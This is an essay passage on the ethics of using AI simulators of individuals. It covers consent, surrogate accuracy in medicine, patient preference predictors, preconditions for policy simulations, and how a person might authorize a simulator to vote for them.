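Many objections to simulators depend on their errors, so a nearly perfect simulator is a harder test of the argument that predicting a choice is not obtaining consent. In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants to let a company train an AI system on its patients' records. It has simulators of all 10,000 patients, which predict with 99% accuracy whether a patient would agree. The hospital considers skipping the consent forms and handing over the records of every patient predicted to agree.

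The errors could still fall mostly on the minority, as in the example of the absent employees. If 500 patients would refuse, all 100 errors could be among them, and the hospital would hand over the records of a fifth of those who object.

Better simulators could fix that, but not another problem, which Enoch illustrates with an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. Someone wants to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. The colleague would gladly agree if asked, but would resent it if someone took it without asking. Even if a simulator predicted the colleague's answer perfectly, a borrower who took the book without asking would still have done something the colleague objects to. Patients may feel the same way about their records.

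Asking patients also lets them find out what the company plans to do, set conditions, or refuse without giving a reason. A hospital that asks has to accept an answer it did not expect. If it treated predictions as consent, a patient's objection would look like the one wrong prediction in a hundred. People are sovereign only if their real answers override the predictions, however accurate the simulator has been.

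High accuracy strengthens the evidence. In an emergency, with no time to reach anyone, a prediction that is right 99% of the time would be a better guide than most doctors have now. Accuracy can also make a wrong less serious. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible, and that hypothetical consent might do the same. A hospital that used only the records of patients who would have agreed would treat its patients less badly than one that used everybody's. Some acts are so minor that a good guess is enough, such as touching a sleeping passenger's arm at the last stop. Sharing medical records is not that minor, and the hospital could have sent the forms.

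### Three separate permissions

Even when people do give consent, it is easy to assume they agreed to more than they did. Someone who agrees to an interview may not have agreed to anything beyond the interview itself.

| Permission | What it allows | What it leaves open | What withdrawal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To use the data | Reading and analyzing an interview | Whether anyone may imitate the speaker | Deleting the interview |
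| To build the simulator | Predicting the person's answers | Whether anyone may act on the predictions | Deleting the model, or retraining it |
| To let its output count | Treating a prediction as the person's vote or rating | Decisions outside the agreed subject | Removing the vote while the decision is open |

The second permission matters even if nobody acts on a prediction. A nurse might give an interview about working conditions and later learn that the hospital can ask a simulator whether the nurse would join a strike. The nurse never disclosed whether they would, and the answer could do harm whether or not it is right. Stanford HAI lists privacy and reputation among the risks of such simulators and calls for consent mechanisms and monitoring, because the models hold sensitive data and can mimic the person.

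Technical precautions help mostly with the first permission. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that developers can run a language model on a local computer, so they don't have to send private messages to an outside company. This protects the messages from outsiders but doesn't settle whether anyone may imitate the person who wrote them. Messages also contain the words of other people, who may not have given any permission.

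How easily a person can withdraw depends on how the developer built the simulator. If the person's record is only in the prompt, deleting it is enough. A developer can also delete an adapter trained on one person. Withdrawing from a model fine-tuned on a thousand people's answers is harder, because each person's influence remains in the shared weights until the developer retrains the model.

A company that uses simulated ratings only as evidence about chatbot quality may need just the first two permissions. But if it claims that the raters decided how the chatbot should behave, each rater must have agreed to let a simulator decide for them.

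### How well relatives answer for patients

When a patient cannot consent and has left no usable instructions, a surrogate, usually a close relative, makes the decision. In many countries the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that the right decision is the one the patient would have made. A simulator can help answer the factual question, but its accuracy has no bearing on whether the moral claim is true.

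Relatives are only moderately good at predicting which treatments a patient would choose. The best-known evidence is a 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, which covered 16 studies. The studies used hypothetical scenarios because, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, researchers cannot ask incapacitated patients what they want. Patients said which treatments they would want, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. They were more accurate on scenarios about the patient's current health (79%) than on those involving dementia (58%), where families most need accurate predictions.

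Even a high score can reflect little knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered treatments for a stroke. Researchers often correct such results for chance with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the first scenario, patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have done slightly better. Chance alone would have produced 95.1% agreement, so kappa was only 0.18. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. Relatives, like many simulators,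 can know what most people want without knowing how a particular patient differs from them.

Later research has found broadly similar results. The studies of dementia collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. The evidence that talking beforehand improves accuracy is mixed. One study in the dementia review linked earlier discussion to much higher accuracy, while the 2006 review found no benefit from one-time conversations. *I Wish I Knew* reports that discussion mainly makes surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know.

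But a relative's authority doesn't depend only on accuracy. A patient may have appointed her husband because she trusts him to decide, including in situations neither of them foresaw. He keeps that authority even if he guesses wrong, because she chose him. A simulator she never heard of doesn't have it, even if it is more accurate. This argument is weaker for relatives whom the law picks by default. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

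### Predicting a patient's choice from their own record

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan to survey many people about hypothetical treatments, find out how choices vary with characteristics such as age, religion and education, and use the pattern to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics replied that respecting a patient means relying on her own values, not on those of people who resemble her.

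Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded to this criticism in a 2024 proposal. They describe a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The proposed personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, would be a language model fine-tuned on material about her, such as health records, emails and answers to questionnaires. Ideally, she would have chosen the material herself. Developers could give her medical answers more influence than her shopping history by training the model on them more often. The P4 would predict which treatment she would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be about both.

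Nobody has yet tested a complete P4. The closest test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It compared three statistical models: one used demographics, one used information likely to be in health records, and one used richer personal data. Two critics of the P4, Starke and Jox, helped develop them. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. The comparison with partners is useful because the models and partners predicted the same people's answers. But the 70.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate it would have been to always guess the most common answer.

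Language models have had smaller and easier tests. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore train an agent based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them in five scenarios. The participants and the agent agreed 86.7% of the time. But participants entered their preferences at the start of each round, so the agent didn't have to infer much from old records, and they were healthy enough to correct it. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues reached about 70% accuracy with GPT-4, but their 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real cancer patients' answers. Accuracy rose from 53% with five example choices to 64% with ten and then leveled off.

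Some critics think better accuracy would not be enough, because respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the reasons behind her preferences, and only another person can do that. In Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the P4's proponents reply that families don't meet this standard either. If a grandfather has told his family that he wants no treatment in a hopeless coma, they can respect his wish without fully understanding it. The reply is convincing that evidence of a patient's wishes can be used without fully understanding them. It does not show that following a prediction is the same as following an instruction, because the grandfather gave the instruction himself.

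*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that doctors can use clear evidence of a patient's wishes directly, and that without such evidence a model has little to work with. This argument underestimates the cases in between, such as a patient who left twenty years of scattered remarks that no doctor has time to read. A model could find the relevant remarks and show them to the family. Earp and colleagues give the example of an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. His family could judge how much weight to give the email, which they couldn't do with a prediction alone.

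Another worry is that doctors and relatives would hesitate to overrule a predictor known to be more accurate than they are, so its predictions would in practice determine treatment. Relatives seem less deferential than this suggests. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else supported using a predictor, but many wanted surrogates to control how doctors used it. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. An institution that pays for a treatment shouldn't also run the model that predicts whether the patient wants it, because it has a conflict of interest.

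The most promising suggestion is to use the predictor before the patient loses capacity. Earp and colleagues credit other bioethicists with the idea that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to edit and approve. The draft saves effort, and the person can correct errors while they still have capacity, but the directive gets its authority from their approval. However, people may approve a plausible draft without much thought. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* also cites a review in which about 30% of patients later changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways.

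### When requiring consent leaves people without a voice

The people who most need someone to speak for them have often made no arrangements. Most people never write an advance directive. In the study by Sim and colleagues, six of the 15 participants could not name anyone they would trust to decide for them, although nearly all had heard of advance care planning. If they lost capacity, a doctor or a public guardian who had never met them might make the decision. Earp and colleagues argue that even a P4 no better than an average relative could be a major improvement for such patients, because the decision might otherwise not reflect their values at all. Requiring a person's prior consent to build a simulator of them would protect these patients' privacy but ignore their views.

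The same argument applies outside medicine. Few eligible investors signed up for the Vanguard voting program. If investors must opt in before a fund may consider their likely views, its managers will keep voting for everyone else without knowing what they want.

For patients who gave no prior consent, the 2024 P4 proposal lists four options without choosing among them: ask relatives for permission, use only public information, go ahead without permission, or do nothing. The opposing case is strongest when nobody can ask the person and somebody has to decide anyway, as with a patient in a coma who has no relatives. Doctors will either continue or stop treatment, and they need the best evidence available. A guardian could reasonably let them use a simulator built from the patient's medical records, unless the patient had objected to such uses. The guardian would be taking responsibility for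 the decision, not reporting that the patient had consented.

A company that wants patients' opinions of its chatbot fails the first condition, because it can ask them. The investment fund fails it too, but it has to vote somehow, and asking millions of investors about every proposal isn't practical. Its managers could use predictions as evidence, as long as the fund didn't announce that the investors had voted. In both cases, a cheap simulator may also weaken the incentive to ask people, which would leave those who had no say before even less likely to get one.

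### What a simulator may do for each absent person

These arguments support different roles for different kinds of absence.

| Who is absent | Most a simulator should do | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| People whom nobody has asked | Advise on what to ask, and whom | The people themselves |
| People who can answer only late | Decide provisionally, with their prior permission | The person, on returning |
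| People who have lost capacity | Advise | A surrogate, guardian or doctor |
| The dead | Advise on what they meant | An executor or court |
| Those who never could speak for themselves | Nothing | Those responsible for them |
| Future people | Nothing | People alive now |

A provisional decision makes sense only if the group can reverse it. For example, a research team might have to choose by morning which of two safety tests to run on an AI system, while one member is asleep in another time zone. If the member's simulator predicts a 90% chance that the member would prefer the first test, the team can count that as a vote and run the second test later if the member objects. If the choice were whether to delete the only copy of the test data, a 10% chance of error would be too high, and the team should wait.

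For people who have lost capacity, a simulator should only advise, even if they authorized it in advance, because someone has to notice when the situation differs from anything they had in mind. The patient may also still be able to express something that no earlier record contains, as when a man with dementia keeps pushing away a feeding tube. Earp and colleagues accept that such current attitudes can deserve weight of their own. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictors for decisions about a patient's best interests as well. That fits an advisory role, since a patient's likely wishes are relevant to their welfare even when they don't determine what is best.

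The law can limit human proxies to much the same role. Sim and colleagues explain that a patient in Singapore can legally appoint a proxy, but doctors deciding on resuscitation have to consider the patient's best interests and don't have to follow the proxy's instructions or the patient's advance care plan.

Someone reading an ambiguous will might learn from a simulator how the will's author normally used a phrase. They should not use the simulator to add a bequest that the author never made, however likely it seems. Newborns, animals and future people have no personal record from which to build a simulator, so decision-makers should present arguments about the interests of these groups as their own.

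### Preconditions for public policy

Governments can simulate whole populations, and one person's refusal would have little effect on the result. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, published in April 2026, sets three conditions for such uses.

Officials must not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings. Developers would check such a simulation against historical data shaped by past discrimination, so a simulation that matches the data well can reproduce that discrimination. Once a flawed result enters the policy record, developers of later models may treat it as an established baseline. A simulation should play no significant part in the decision unless its developers check it against what the group itself reports, calibrate it with the group's help, and disclose which differences within the group it can't capture.

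The second condition is that members of the group participate at three stages. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before developers build the model, and they should help check the model. Before officials act, members should also receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation. Inviting comments after the model has run would not be enough.

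The third is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated it, and the commissioning party shouldn't control the validation. The proposal gives a legal reason for this. In the United States, people who challenge a policy under equal protection or disparate impact doctrine need a decision they can trace to an identifiable actor. If the decisive choices are hidden inside a simulation, the challengers may have nobody to hold responsible. Developers should therefore publish and update reports on how they built each simulation and how others have used it.

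These conditions are meant to guard against harmful uses of a simulation, which become more dangerous as the simulation becomes more accurate. An accurate simulation of how immigrants respond to government programs could help a city design better services, but it could also help another government plan deportations. People who help design the simulation can object to its use for deportations before it is built.

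A divergence between a simulation and a community's own reports is a reason to investigate both. The proposal goes too far in counting any divergence as a failure of the model, because people also misjudge their own future behavior, as the heirs who expected to keep their parents' wealth managers apparently did. A group's participation is also different from its members' consent. A patients' association may approve a simulation that an individual patient opposes. The association's approval may be enough for an anonymous simulation of hospital waiting times, but simulating that particular patient would still require the patient's own permission.

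### Authorizing a simulator in advance

A simulator cannot consent for someone, but a person can consent to being represented by one. The nurse might sign the following authorization:

- The simulator may vote for me on shift schedules, but not on anything that affects patient safety.
- It may use my interview and my answers to staff surveys, but not my messages.
- It may vote only when it gives one answer a probability of at least 90%.
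- The hospital must notify me of each vote, and I can reverse it within two days of returning to work.
- I can end this arrangement at any time without giving a reason, and it ends after a year unless I renew it.

Each vote within these limits has some authority, because the nurse knowingly accepted the risk of errors. The authorization must also be voluntary. If the hospital gives better shifts to staff who sign, or treats everyone who doesn't reply as having agreed, the signature or silence is weak evidence of consent. Staff who decline should still be able to vote in the ordinary way.

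A narrow scope keeps the simulator close to subjects its record covers, and a yearly renewal limits how outdated that record can become. Notice is more difficult because, at 99% accuracy, the nurse would have to read about 100 notices to find one error, and few people would keep that up. Few of Habermolt's users revised what their agents wrote, so a lack of correction is weak evidence of agreement. The hospital could instead highlight the votes that decided an outcome and those with the lowest predicted probability, and ask the nurse directly about a few others chosen at random.

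The right to reverse a vote does little good if the hospital has already acted on it. The two days in the nurse's authorization therefore begin when the nurse returns to work, and the hospital should delay any decision it couldn't undo. When the nurse reverses a vote, the hospital should also look for earlier votes that relied on the same mistake, such as a wrong prediction about night shifts.

The nurse must be able to withdraw any or all of the three permissions, since the nurse may want to stop the votes but leave the interview available for research, or to have everything deleted. The authorization should also specify what happens if the nurse loses capacity or dies, because the nurse can then no longer withdraw it. Unless the nurse has asked for something else, the simulator should stop voting at that point.
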